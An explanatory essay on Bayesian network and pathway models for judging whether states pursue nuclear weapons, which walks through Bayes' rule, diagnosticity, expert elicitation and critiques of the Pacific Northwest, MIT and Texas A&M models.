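# Bayesian Network and Pathway Models of Nuclear Proliferation, and Whether They Could Be Built for Autonomous AI Agents

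## Weapons programs, indicators and Bayesian networks

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to states that lack them. States that want a weapon usually hide the work, so foreign governments and international inspectors have to judge whether a program exists, which technical route it follows and how close it is to a bomb. Since the 1980s, political scientists, and later engineers at national laboratories and universities, have built formal models to help with that judgment. The models take indicators, which are observable signs that are more likely if a program exists, and calculate a probability from them. Many are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows link variables and observing one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

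A single indicator seldom shows whether a state has a nuclear weapons program, because almost everything such a program needs has some other use. In September 1986 the US Central Intelligence Agency concluded that North Korea's nuclear work amounted to a considerable capability, whether or not it reflected a weapons program. Such evidence could mean that a state wants only electricity and research, that it wants the ability to build a weapon later but hasn't decided to build one, or that it already has a weapons program. Always assuming the worst can produce false alarms. In the 1950s US intelligence estimates wrongly concluded at least twice that Canada, Sweden, Japan and four other countries intended to proliferate.

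Past cases are of limited help because there are so few. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons program, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. (Another summary of the paper gives sixteen launches.) *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation*, by Coles, Dalton and colleagues (2011) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, found too few proliferators to estimate meaningfully how much motivation matters relative to capability. The team used expert judgment instead. Holcombe and Golay (2010), in *Development of a Bayesian Network to Monitor the Probability of Nuclear Proliferation*, say the attraction of Bayesian methods is that they can combine sparse data with specialists' opinions. Those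 opinions still have to be right, and the shortage of cases makes them hard to check.

### The stages of a program

A program begins with a decision, normally secret, by a country's leaders. The state then needs fissile material, which every nuclear weapon requires and which is enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a running reactor, and the state then separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Next, the state designs the device and makes its other parts, a stage called weaponization, and finally it tests the device. Coles, Brothers and colleagues (2009), in *Utility of Social Modeling for Proliferation Assessment*, define state proliferation by much the same steps, and add that the state must intend to end up with at least one weapon.

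Real programs do not always go through the steps in order. A state can work on a weapon design while it produces material, and foreign help can let it skip steps. According to the 2011 report by Coles and colleagues, China supplied Pakistan in the early 1980s with enrichment technology, weapons-grade uranium and a weapon design. Foreign help is not always enough. *Dynamic Agent Based Modeling Using Bayesian Framework* (Elmore, 2014) notes that Libya bought sensitive technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but lacked the domestic capability to complete its weapons program.

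Researchers who want to compare countries use a coarser scale. The political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way use a dataset of 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and classify each country in each year as not interested, exploring, pursuing or acquiring. Roughly, a state explores when it looks into the option, pursues when it runs an active program and acquires when it gets a weapon. The exploring and pursuing categories don't identify the technical route, and a state can stay in one category for decades while its engineers make a great deal of progress.

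Researchers also disagree about where the boundaries lie. Jo and Gartzke, two political scientists with a rival dataset, code Egypt as never having had a weapons program because its ambitions did not turn into one. Singh and Way's updated dates have Egypt pursuing weapons from 1965 to 1974. Jo and Gartzke start South Africa's program in 1971, Singh and Way start it in 1974, and only Jo and Gartzke credit Sweden and Yugoslavia with full programs, according to Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complained that researchers rarely test whether their findings survive a change of coding. With so few positive cases, reclassifying two or three countries could affect the findings a good deal.

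### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Here probability means a degree of belief, a number between zero and one. In its usual form, which *Nuclear data evaluation with Bayesian networks* (2021) sets out in a short primer, the rule for a hypothesis H and evidence E is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence. Anyone who writes the rule once for "there is a program" and once for "there is no program", and divides one by the other, gets rid of it:

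$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the odds that a program exists, given the evidence. The right side is the prior odds, which are the odds before the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if a program exists than if none does. An indicator with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks alarming.

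Suppose the prior probability that a state has a weapons program is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The figure is invented but plausible. Way and Weeks found active pursuit in 2.1% to 2.7% of country-years, depending on the dataset, excluding dictatorships in which one leader dominates the state. Suppose analysts then see large foreign orders for specialized equipment, with a likelihood ratio of 5, a recruitment drive for nuclear engineers, with a ratio of 4, and a new guarded industrial site, with a ratio of 3. If the signs are independent, the ratios multiply to 60, the odds become 60 to 49, and the probability of a program rises to 60/109, or about 55%.

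The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If recruitment would be visible in 70% of states with a program and 17.5% of states without one, then its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.825, or about 0.36, and lowers a 2% probability of a program to 0.7%. The weight of a clean inspection likewise depends on how good the inspectors are. If they would detect a program 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability from 2% to 0.2%.

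The 55% figure assumes that the signs are independent given whether or not there is a program, and they very likely are not. A state that is expanding its nuclear industry fast, for whatever reason, will order equipment, hire engineers and put fences around new sites, so after the first sign the others add little evidence. If the three together have a likelihood ratio of only 8, the odds become 8 to 49 and the probability falls to 8/57, about 14%, even though the ratio for each sign on its own is unchanged.

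Changing the prior affects the posterior about as much. The one-man dictatorships that Way and Weeks studied pursued nuclear weapons in 5.4% to 7% of country-years. With a prior of 7%, the same joint likelihood ratio of 8 gives a posterior of 38%.

### From a list of signs to a network

A Bayesian network shows which variables, such as indicators, depend on which others. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node (the parent) to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node with parents has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has only a prior.

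For the example, the modeler puts a node between the program and the signs: "rapid nuclear build-up". One arrow runs from "weapons program" to "build-up", and three more run from "build-up" to the three signs. Let 80% of states with a weapons program be in the middle of a build-up, against 10% of states without one. The rest of the invented numbers are these:

| Sign | If build-up | If no build-up | If program | If no program | Likelihood ratio |
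|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment orders | 43% | 3% | 35% | 7% | 5 |
| Recruitment | 85% | 10% | 70% | 17.5% | 4 |
| Guarded site | 50% | 10% | 42% | 14% | 3 |

The modeler supplies only the two "build-up" columns, and the others follow by arithmetic. For example, the probability that a state with a program shows the equipment orders is 0.8 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.35. Each sign keeps its individual ratio of 5, 4 or 3, but the ratio for all three together is much lower than their product of 60. The probability of seeing all three is 0.146 if there is a program and 0.0185 if there is not, a ratio of 7.9, which puts the probability of a program at 14%.

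The three signs are evidence of a program only because they are evidence of a build-up, their common parent, and this limits how far they can raise the probability of a program. A build-up is only eight times as likely with a program as without one (80% against 10%). If the government announces the build-up and inspectors confirm it, the probability of a program rises to 14% straight away, and the three signs, or a dozen more of the same sort, then add nothing. To get past 14%, an analyst needs evidence linked to the program by some other path, such as a document on weapon design.

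An observation at one node changes the probabilities in the rest of the network in both directions. Before any observation, the probability of a build-up is 11% and that of visible recruitment is 19%. If the equipment orders are discovered, the software works backward, raising the probability of a build-up to 65% and that of a weapons program from 2% to 9%. It also works forward from the build-up, raising the probability of recruitment, which nobody has checked yet, to 59%. Elmore applies this to a network covering enrichment, reprocessing, weaponization and testing, where the other side can use a discovery in one part to decide where to direct its limited effort next.

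The network also needs only nine probabilities. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible combinations, so a complete table would need 31 separate probabilities. The reduction comes entirely from the arrows the modeler left out. Each time modelers leave out an arrow, they assume that two variables do not directly depend on each other, which may be wrong.

Civil nuclear power shows what such a claim can do. Suppose the build-up has a second parent, a civil power plan, with the following table:

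| Weapons program | Civil power plan | Probability of build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% |
| Yes | No | 78% |
| No | Yes | 80% |
| No | No | 1% |

If about 11% of states have a civil plan, these rows average out to the earlier 80% and 10%. But the probability of a weapons program after a confirmed build-up now depends on whether the country has a civil plan. It is only 2.4% where analysts know that one exists, because the plan explains the construction, and 61% where they have ruled one out.

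That calculation has no arrow between the civil plan and the weapons program, so it treats them as unconnected. Researchers differ on whether they are. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which draws on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements, concludes that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance are more likely to start weapons programs, especially when they face security threats. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programs have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, partly because such programs create political obstacles to doing so. These findings may both hold, since foreign assistance is different from having an energy program. But a modeler must still decide whether to include the arrow, and the 2.4% figure depends on that decision.

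### Gates, and tables that grow too large

Some tables contain only zeros and ones, such as those for AND gates, which are steps that need all of their inputs, and OR gates, which are steps that need any one of them. Building a weapon is an AND gate because it needs both fissile material and a working design. Getting the material is an OR gate because either the uranium route or the plutonium route is enough. If a state has independent chances of 30% of succeeding with uranium, 20% of succeeding with plutonium and 50% of producing a design, its chance of getting material is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, and its chance of a weapon is 22%. Closing the plutonium route completely only lowers the chance of a weapon to 15%, while halving the chance of a design lowers it to 11%.

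The assumption of independence is doubtful here too, because a state that works on both routes at once can use much of the same knowledge for each. Elmore raises this objection to methods that score every route separately.

Most relations in proliferation are less strict than a gate, so the size of the table becomes a problem. A node with thirteen yes-or-no parents has 2 to the power of 13, or 8,192, rows, too many for any expert to fill in sensibly. One remedy is the "noisy" OR gate, which Coles and colleagues used in one version of their 2011 network. Each cause has its own probability of producing the effect, and the effect fails to appear only if every cause that is present fails independently. If two causes with probabilities of 80% and 70% are both present, the effect occurs with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 94%. Thirteen causes then need only thirteen numbers. Grouping the causes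 under intermediate nodes also shrinks the tables, as does reversing the arrows so that each indicator has one parent. The arithmetic doesn't require arrows to run from cause to effect, although a causal layout is easier to reason about.

The numbers can come from data, experts or both. How an analyst questions the experts makes a difference. Sophie Carr, in a doctoral thesis on belief networks for intelligence data, found conditional probabilities the least troublesome to ask for. Carr would ask for likelihood values only from people who regularly work with ratios or uncertain information.

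### Diagnosticity

An analyst with a limited budget wants to know which indicator to look for next. The likelihood ratio is a poor guide, because it leaves out how often the sign turns up. Diagnosticity is the better measure: the amount by which checking an indicator should reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis, on average. Modelers measure uncertainty as entropy. For a variable X with possible values x₁ to xₙ it is

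$$U(X) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\,\log_2 p(x_i)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A yes-or-no question at 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain either way has none. The diagnosticity of an indicator E for a hypothesis H is the entropy now, minus the entropy that the analyst should expect after looking:

$$D = U(H) - \sum_{e} P(e)\,U(H \mid e)$$

At a prior of 2%, the entropy is 0.141 bits. An analyst would see recruitment in 18.55% of cases. If it appears, the probability of a program rises to 7.5% and the entropy rises to 0.386 bits, because a probability of 7.5% leaves more uncertainty than one of 2%. If it does not appear, the probability drops to 0.7% and the entropy to 0.063 bits. The expected entropy is 0.1855 × 0.386 + 0.8145 × 0.063, or about 0.123 bits, and the diagnosticity is about 0.019 bits.

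The same calculation gives 0.009 bits for equipment orders, half as much as for recruitment, even though their likelihood ratio is higher (5 versus 4). This is because 65% of programs in the example would show no such orders, so a search usually finds none, and finding none is only weak evidence that there is no program. Both figures are small compared with the initial uncertainty of 0.141 bits, roughly as one should expect from weak indicators.

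An indicator's diagnosticity also depends on what analysts already know. Once they have confirmed the build-up, all three signs have a diagnosticity of zero. Coles and colleagues regarded the measure as a way to rank variables whose relative importance was hard to judge from Singh and Way's statistical regressions, but they did not settle how to compare the two kinds of ranking.

### Who built the models, and for which question

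The Pacific Northwest group studied how inclined a state is to seek a weapon. *Assessing State Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* proposes using the group's network to decide which countries deserve attention first and as one component of safeguards evaluations. The laboratory later built networks, described in *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment*, that combine many kinds of information about a country's nuclear activities, down to the characteristics of single facilities. According to *Developing a Validation Methodology for Expert-Informed Bayesian Network Models* (2014), these networks were meant to let analysts without deep technical training draw on the knowledge of technical experts.

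Engineers at Texas A&M University started with a state that has already decided to proliferate. Mella (2011), in *Pathways Analysis for State Proliferators*, extended an earlier network by Corey Freeman to estimate the most likely path such a state would take. Elmore later put a network of this kind inside a simulation in which some actors try to build weapons and others try to stop them. The two groups also worked together on predicting which states will proliferate. White, Coles and Subbaiah (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Using Correlates of Sensitive Technologies and Expert Judgement*, describe a joint network that draws on states' geographic closeness and political relations. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Holcombe and Golay wanted to give decision makers an estimate of the danger from a particular country, and the factors behind it, that could be updated as events occurred.

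Safeguards analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear programs, have a narrower task. *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation* (Tabirian, 2015) reports a talk in which Regine Schuler, an analyst at the agency, said they need credible assurance that states are keeping their obligations and diverting no nuclear material. To get that assurance, they can list the routes to weapons-usable material and cover them without first deciding whether anyone intends to take one. A more recent model, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), deals with the chance that secret attempts escape discovery. It multiplies the rate of attempts by the probability that each goes undetected, and adds up the result over a planning period.

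## Estimating whether a state wants a nuclear weapon

Scoring a country's inclination to build nuclear weapons predates the networks. In 1984 the political scientist Stephen Meyer listed fifteen conditions that might make a government more or less likely to seek the bomb, such as a nuclear threat, a lost war or a reputation for peacefulness. He combined them into a "nuclear propensity" between 0 and 1. Coles and colleagues note that Pakistan's score rises sharply from about 1970. Pakistan began its weapons program in 1972.

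The network that Coles and colleagues published in 2011 has the same purpose. An analyst enters roughly twenty facts about one country in one year, and the network returns a probability for each of five levels of propensity: very low, low, moderate, high and very high. A result of 40% for "high" means a 40% chance that the country belongs in that category, not a 40% chance that it has a weapons program. The model doesn't specify what share of countries in that category go on to start a program, or how soon.

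Three nodes directly affect the result. Motivation is how strongly the country is driven to want a weapon. Nuclear capability covers its economy, its technical skills and its access to nuclear material. The third node covers the barriers that treaties and inspections create. The team added it later because political scientists had paid little attention to those barriers.

### The data behind the nodes

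Most of the inputs come from two datasets that political scientists built to test theories by regression. Singh and Way group their variables into technology, a state's external situation and its internal politics. The network's inputs from their dataset include the average number of militarized disputes a state had over five years, whether it had a lasting rival, whether a major power had promised to defend it, and its foreign trade as a share of its economy. Jo and Gartzke, whose data run mostly from 1939 to 1992, divide their variables into opportunity and willingness. They also treat having a weapons program and having a weapon as separate outcomes, the second possible only after the first.

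Some of these variables are simple counts and others take some calculation. Jo and Gartzke measure the conventional military threat to state i by comparing its strength with that of all its rivals j:

$$T_i = \ln\left(1 + \frac{\sum_j C_j}{C_i}\right)$$

Here C is an index of national strength that combines soldiers, military spending, total and urban population, steel output and energy use. A state without rivals scores 0, and a state whose rivals have a combined C three times its own scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The logarithm reduces the extreme scores that very small states with large rivals would otherwise get. The network then sorts the scores into none, low, medium and high.

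Coles and colleagues merged the two datasets and added treaty memberships and a measure of regional stability, for a total of 60 variables and 11,204 observations. They also recoded the outcomes. Singh and Way had marked only the year in which a country moved to a new stage, so the team filled in every year until its next move. A country that explored for ten years now counts as exploring in each of them. This gives many more positive observations, but successive years from the same country are far from independent.

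For treaties, the team made up a points system with two scores. One measures how far the agreements obstruct a weapons program, and the other how far they reduce the wish for one:

| Agreement in force | Barrier points | Points for motivation not to proliferate |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement (inspection of all declared nuclear material) | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with a small quantities protocol (lighter duties for states with little material) | 1 | 1 |
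| The same, with the Additional Protocol (wider access for inspectors) | 3 | 3 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1 | 2 |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zone | 2 | 3 |

A country gets points for only one of the first three rows. A country with a basic safeguards agreement, the test ban and a weapon-free zone would score 5 of 6 points for barriers and 6 of 8 for motivation. The earliest of these agreements dates from 1972 and the Additional Protocol from 1997. Every country therefore scores zero for the first quarter-century of the nuclear age, so the data for those years cannot be used to test whether such agreements make a difference.

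On the capability side, the node for available fissile material counts uranium deposits as well as processed uranium, although ore needs extensive processing before it can be used in a weapon. Deposits also count toward a seven-part index of nuclear technology, so the same ore raises a country's capability twice. Another node holds the square of income per person, which the team took from Singh and Way's regressions. Squaring income lets a regression fit a curve, but it serves no such purpose in a network that sorts countries into categories, because it leaves their order unchanged.

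### Reversing the arrows

The team built two versions of the network. In the first, which it calls causal, arrows run from causes to effects through three intermediate nodes. Seven indicators, such as disputes, allies and neighbors' nuclear capabilities, feed "geopolitical security". Two feed "domestic conditions", and three feed "integration into the world community". These three nodes and the treaty score for motivation feed the motivation node, which therefore has four parents instead of thirteen.

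The intermediate nodes make the model easier to follow and keep its probability tables small. If all thirteen indicators were direct parents of motivation, the table for motivation would need 8,192 rows even if each indicator had only two values. At least three of the indicators (conventional threat, level of democracy and the share of democracies nearby) have four values each, so the table would need at least 65,536 rows.

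The second version, called diagnostic, drops the intermediate nodes and reverses the arrows so they run from motivation to each of the thirteen indicators. Each indicator then has a single parent with three levels (low, moderate and high), so the thirteen tables have only 39 rows in total. The expert also has an easier question to answer. The expert judges how often a highly motivated state would have, say, a nuclear-armed rival, rather than how motivated a state with some combination of thirteen characteristics would be.

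One reason for the change was ease. The other was that the causal version responded too weakly to changes in its inputs. A weak response is expected when evidence has to pass through an intermediate node. Suppose domestic unrest raises the probability of poor domestic conditions from 30% to 60%, and poor conditions raise the probability of high motivation from 20% to 40%. Unrest then raises the probability of high motivation only from 26% to 32%. Coles and colleagues judged the diagnostic version the better predictor and used it for their tests.

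But the diagnostic version also assumes that the thirteen indicators are independent once the level of motivation is known, and several overlap heavily. The network has one node for rivalry and another for conventional threat, which Jo and Gartzke calculate from a list of a state's rivals. It also has one node for a state's own disputes and another for regional stability, which is the average number of disputes among the countries of a region. Some of the extra sensitivity that the team liked therefore probably comes from double counting, as when equipment orders, recruitment and a guarded site are treated as separate evidence but all reflect one build-up.

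Reversing the arrows also affects what an analyst can use the model for. Coles and colleagues give an example in which the analyst strengthens a country's treaty commitments, and its estimated motivation and propensity both fall. They offer this as a way to explore the effect of a stronger nonproliferation regime. In the diagnostic version, however, treaty membership is a sign of low motivation, not a cause. A government that freely joins a treaty probably has little interest in the bomb, but one that joins under pressure may want it as much as before, and the network does not distinguish between the two cases. North Korea belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which all members except five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

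The barriers node doesn't have this problem because its arrow still runs from cause to effect. A policymaker who wants to know how a treaty would affect a country's motivation needs the causal version.

Both versions treat each country-year separately, so a state's estimate depends only on its current statistics, even if it was pursuing a weapon the year before. The arrows also cannot form loops, so neither version can represent an arms race in which two rivals keep raising each other's motivation. The team sketched a separate simulation with such feedback, but it remained a draft.

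### Motivation against capability

Only some of the probabilities come from data. For nodes without parents, the team divided each variable into categories and used the frequencies in the merged dataset. For example, it divided the share of democracies in a region at 25%, 30% and 35%.

The team had planned for software to learn the other tables from the data too, but this proved infeasible. No dataset has a column for "domestic conditions" or the other intermediate nodes of the causal version, and the structure of the diagnostic version made learning difficult. Coles and colleagues also wanted to keep the data for testing the finished model, which is a good reason not to fit the tables to it, so they used expert judgment instead. Booker describes a similar situation in writing about the risk that nuclear deterrence fails. The historical cases are few and open to different readings, and theory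 is too weak to make up for this.

The most important table gives the propensity for each combination of motivation and capability. To fill it, the team started from a simple formula:

$$\text{Risk} = 3 \times \text{motivation} + 2 \times \text{capability}$$

Both variables take the values 0, 1 and 2, which gives nine scores:

| | Low motivation | Moderate motivation | High motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
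| Low capability | 0 (very low) | 3 (low) | 6 (moderate) |
| Moderate capability | 2 (low) | 5 (moderate) | 8 (high) |
| High capability | 4 (moderate) | 7 (high) | 10 (very high) |

The team then wrote a row of five probabilities for each cell, guided by its label, and later modified the table to include the barriers node. The weights did not come from data. Coles and colleagues thought motivation should count for more, since no state builds a weapon without deciding to. They compared ratios of 3 to 1 and 3 to 2, found that both gave similar risk levels, and chose 3 to 2.

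The two ratios rank countries differently, though. With 3 to 1, a moderately motivated state with little capability scores 3, and a highly capable state with little motivation scores 2. With 3 to 2, the capable state scores 4 and moves ahead. The choice of weight alone therefore makes a rich industrial country with no evident interest in the bomb a greater concern than a poor one with some interest.

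Adding the two terms was also a choice. It means that either motivation or capability is enough to create some risk. An index by Jon Phillips, which the team reviewed, multiplies them instead:

$$\Phi = \text{capability} \times (1 - \text{regime effectiveness}) \times \text{motivation}$$

Each term in Phillips's product lies between 0 and 1, so a state with no motivation scores zero however advanced its industry is. Coles and colleagues defend using a sum instead, because a motivated state can acquire capability over time and having the capability may itself tempt a government. The sum makes sense for long-range warning, but Phillips's product seems better for estimating whether a state wants a weapon now, because a state can be capable of building one without wanting it.

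### Three experts and thirteen cards

The thirteen tables that link motivation to its indicators came from a different procedure. The team first drafted tables that seemed reasonable one at a time, then decided that they should also reflect how important each indicator was relative to the rest. It wrote the names of the indicators on cards and had three experts at the laboratory put them in order. The results, with the final diagnosticity of each indicator, were as follows:

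| Indicator | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Combined rank | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors' nuclear capability | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.312 |
| Treaty score for motivation | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.329 |
| Disputes | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.265 |
| Allies | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.171 |
| NPT ratification | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Regional stability | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0.092 |
| Rivalry | 11 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.098 |
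| Conventional threat | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.080 |
| Domestic unrest | 8 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 0.074 |
| Diplomatic isolation | 7 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0.048 |
| Economic interdependence | 5 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 0.086 |
| Level of democracy | 13 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0.068 |
| Share of democracies nearby | 12 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 0.026 |

The three experts agreed that democracy mattered little and treaties mattered a good deal, but they disagreed widely on other indicators. One ranked conventional threat first, while the others ranked it eighth and tenth. Economic interdependence was fifth on one list and last on another. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. It is only 0.18 for the first and second experts, compared with 0.65 for the first and third and 0.60 for the second and third.

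The combined ranking hides the disagreement among the three experts. It places conventional threat eighth, although a plain average of their rankings would have placed it sixth. A user who opens the finished network sees a weak node for conventional threat and cannot tell that one of the experts would have made it the strongest.

Three is a normal number of experts. Renooij (2001), in *Probability elicitation for belief networks*, reports that research on group judgment suggests about three is best. Renooij also notes that experts dislike writing down numerical probabilities, because numbers suggest more accuracy than they feel they can offer. Sorting cards avoids this problem, but it gives the modeler much less information than probabilities would, and someone still has to turn the order into numbers.

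Coles and colleagues did this by trial and error. They changed the probabilities in each table, had the software recalculate the diagnosticity of every indicator, and repeated these steps until the order roughly matched the experts' ranking. Economic interdependence, for example, was eleventh on the combined list but ended up with the eighth-highest diagnosticity.

A ranking does not determine the tables, however, because different tables can have the same diagnosticity. Suppose the prior probability that a state is motivated is 50%. One indicator appears in 80% of motivated states and 40% of the others, and a second appears in 60% and 20%. Both have a diagnosticity of about 0.12 bits. Finding the first indicator raises the probability of motivation to 67%, and its absence lowers it to 25%. For the second, the corresponding figures are 75% and 33%. The card rankings provide no basis for choosing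 between the two tables, although the choice could shift a country from one level of propensity to the next.

The experts may also have been judging something other than diagnosticity. They ranked factors by their importance to motivation, which most people would take to mean how strongly a factor drives a government to seek nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed neighbor could be a very strong motive and still have low diagnosticity, because few states have one.

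Two results from Singh and Way's data offer a rough check on the experts' ranking. The first is from a regression that models how soon a state acquires a weapon. According to Coles and colleagues' summary, a lasting rivalry raises the risk by 743% and more frequent disputes raise it by 52%. The experts, by contrast, ranked disputes well above rivalry. The second result is from a network that Coles and colleagues built around the same data in 2009. Four of its seven most diagnostic variables measured wealth or industry, and the other three were disputes, rivalry and level of democracy. The experts later ranked level of democracy second from last. They ranked alliances fourth, but alliances were not among the network's top seven.

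Neither result proves the experts wrong, because both concern whether states acquire a weapon rather than whether they want one, and very few states have acquired one. In the regression, only industrial capacity has an effect clearly distinguishable from chance.

Around this time, the laboratory was looking for better ways to question experts. *Parameterizing Bayesian network Representations of Social-Behavioral Models by Expert Elicitation* proposes conjoint analysis, a market research technique in which people judge whole cases and a statistician works out how much weight they gave each feature. For proliferation, experts could rate invented countries instead of sorting the names of variables. Their ratings would show whether they give extra weight to certain combinations, such as a strong rival and no ally, which a list of single indicators cannot show. Dalton, Brothers and colleagues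 (2010) compared several elicitation methods in a small trial, and their concerns included feasibility and cost.

### Two networks with other inputs

The network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Holcombe first set out in a 2008 thesis under Golay's supervision, also gets its probabilities from theory and expert opinion. It differs in what the user enters. The Pacific Northwest inputs are mostly annual statistics, and a country's trade or its five-year average of disputes will hardly move when a defector arrives with documents. Holcombe and Golay enter historical and current events instead. (The Pacific Northwest team handled incoming evidence with a separate program, BACH.)

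Holcombe and Golay start from the observation that experts do not agree on any universal causes of proliferation, and that the existing nuclear powers had different reasons for their programs. This is a good reason to use a method that can take many kinds of evidence. It is also a reason not to apply the same probability tables to every country, as a single network does unless it has nodes that distinguish kinds of country.

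Coles and colleagues found the same difficulty in their data, where most of the relationships they expected between variables did not hold across all countries. For example, the correlation between pursuing a weapon and having nuclear technology was 0.89 in Libya, 0.39 in South Africa and −0.48 in Switzerland. They suggest that Switzerland had the expertise but no interest in a weapon. They concluded that such correlations were probably specific to each country, but the network applies the same probabilities to all of them.

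The joint network of White and colleagues has a firmer statistical base, drawing on academic studies of states' geography and political relations and on data and ideas from Fuhrmann and Tkach at Texas A&M. Experts have a smaller role. They adjust the historical frequencies, because the factors behind a decision to seek nuclear weapons change over time and frequencies from the Cold War may be misleading. But nobody can check these adjustments until new cases occur, and new cases are rare.

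### Whether the tables only repeat the experts

All three networks are open to the objection that tables filled in by experts restate expert opinion as numbers. This is easy to see in the Pacific Northwest model. The experts ranked neighbors' nuclear capability first and disputes third, and the team adjusted the tables until these indicators had high diagnosticity. Later in the same report, the team runs the diagnosticity calculation to show what analysts can do with the model, and finds that international security variables matter most, which was already one of the inputs. Montgomery and Sagan had already complained that the findings of quantitative proliferation studies are mostly things experts already know, and the complaint applies more strongly to a model that gets its numbers from experts.

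The tables are also hard to correct from experience, because each of the thirteen gives the probability of an indicator at a certain level of motivation, and no dataset records motivation. Researchers can count how many states with a weapons program had a lasting rival, but not how many moderately motivated states had one. Renooij regards this as a common problem with belief networks and advises modelers to tell nervous experts that there are no right or wrong answers, only honest ones. That may well improve cooperation, but a table can accurately record an expert's opinion and still be wrong about states.

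The builders reply that putting opinions into a network makes them explicit, adjustable and open to checking. *Assessing State Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes the approach as using political scientists' theories in a "quantitative and transparent way". Coles and colleagues call their network a "living" model, in which anyone with better information can change a probability and see how the results change. Whitney, White and colleagues (2011), from the same laboratory, list among the main benefits of such networks that researchers can criticize them empirically and compare them with rival models. Repeating what experts think is much of the purpose of the laboratory's later networks, which are meant to help analysts without technical training.

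The reply is strongest on combining evidence, which people do badly. Renooij describes an experiment in which subjects read an uninformative description of a man from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Their median estimate of the probability that he was an engineer was 50%, when it should have been 30%. Experts who are asked directly about a country may ignore the rarity of weapons programs in the same way, whereas a network applies its priors every time. The network's estimate can therefore differ from the one its experts would have given directly, and it may be better if their separate judgments are sound and the network's arrows are right.

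The record on openness is more mixed. Coles and colleagues took the probabilities for their first small network, in June 2009, from one expert and did not publish them. The team disclosed much more in the 2011 report, including all three rankings, without which readers could not see how far the experts disagreed. But the report gives no argument for the particular probabilities in its thirteen tables, because the team arrived at them by trial and error. The team could also have built one network for each expert and checked which countries changed level. If it made little difference whether conventional threat ranked first or tenth, the disagreement would not matter much.

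Coles and colleagues ran the finished model on past years, and 59% of the time it came closer to Singh and Way's classification than a version with only technical inputs did. They propose to keep adjusting the probabilities until the results for past years fit as closely as possible. This would probably improve the fit, but they could then no longer test the model on the data they had kept out of the tables for that purpose. Too few countries have ever launched a weapons program to provide a second set of cases.

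## Estimating which technical route a state will take

A government that has decided to seek a weapon must still choose between enriched uranium and plutonium, and then among several ways of making either one. Its choice determines what foreign analysts should look for. The Pacific Northwest network doesn't address this choice, because it uses a country's wars, alliances and treaties, which are weak evidence about its engineering. A series of models from Texas A&M University starts from the engineering instead. The arrows in these models have a firmer basis than expert opinion, because physics determines which inputs each route needs, but the probabilities still depend heavily on judgment.

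### From resources to motives

The series originally focused on terrorists. NSSPI, the university's Nuclear Security Science and Policy Institute, describes the project as a response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The project aims to predict how an organization would try to get a nuclear weapon, update that prediction as new evidence arrives, and judge how serious a threat the organization poses. Charlton and Ford presented an early tool at a conference in 2007.

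Ford (2008), in *Assessment Tool for Nuclear Material Acquisition Pathways*, drew a network with one node for every material, facility and kind of expertise that a terrorist group or rogue state would need to obtain weapons-usable material. Ford used historical cases and published expert opinion to estimate the resources each node requires. The user enters the organization's resources and whatever it already has, and the program works out which path the organization would most likely attempt.

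The prediction depends on resources, so two organizations with the same money, staff and starting point get the same prediction, even if one wants a single crude device and the other a large arsenal. Corey Freeman's thesis of the same year, *Bayesian network analysis of nuclear acquisitions*, also considered motives. In its Bayesian network, the organization's motives and main resources set a prior probability for each route, and evidence about its activities updates these probabilities.

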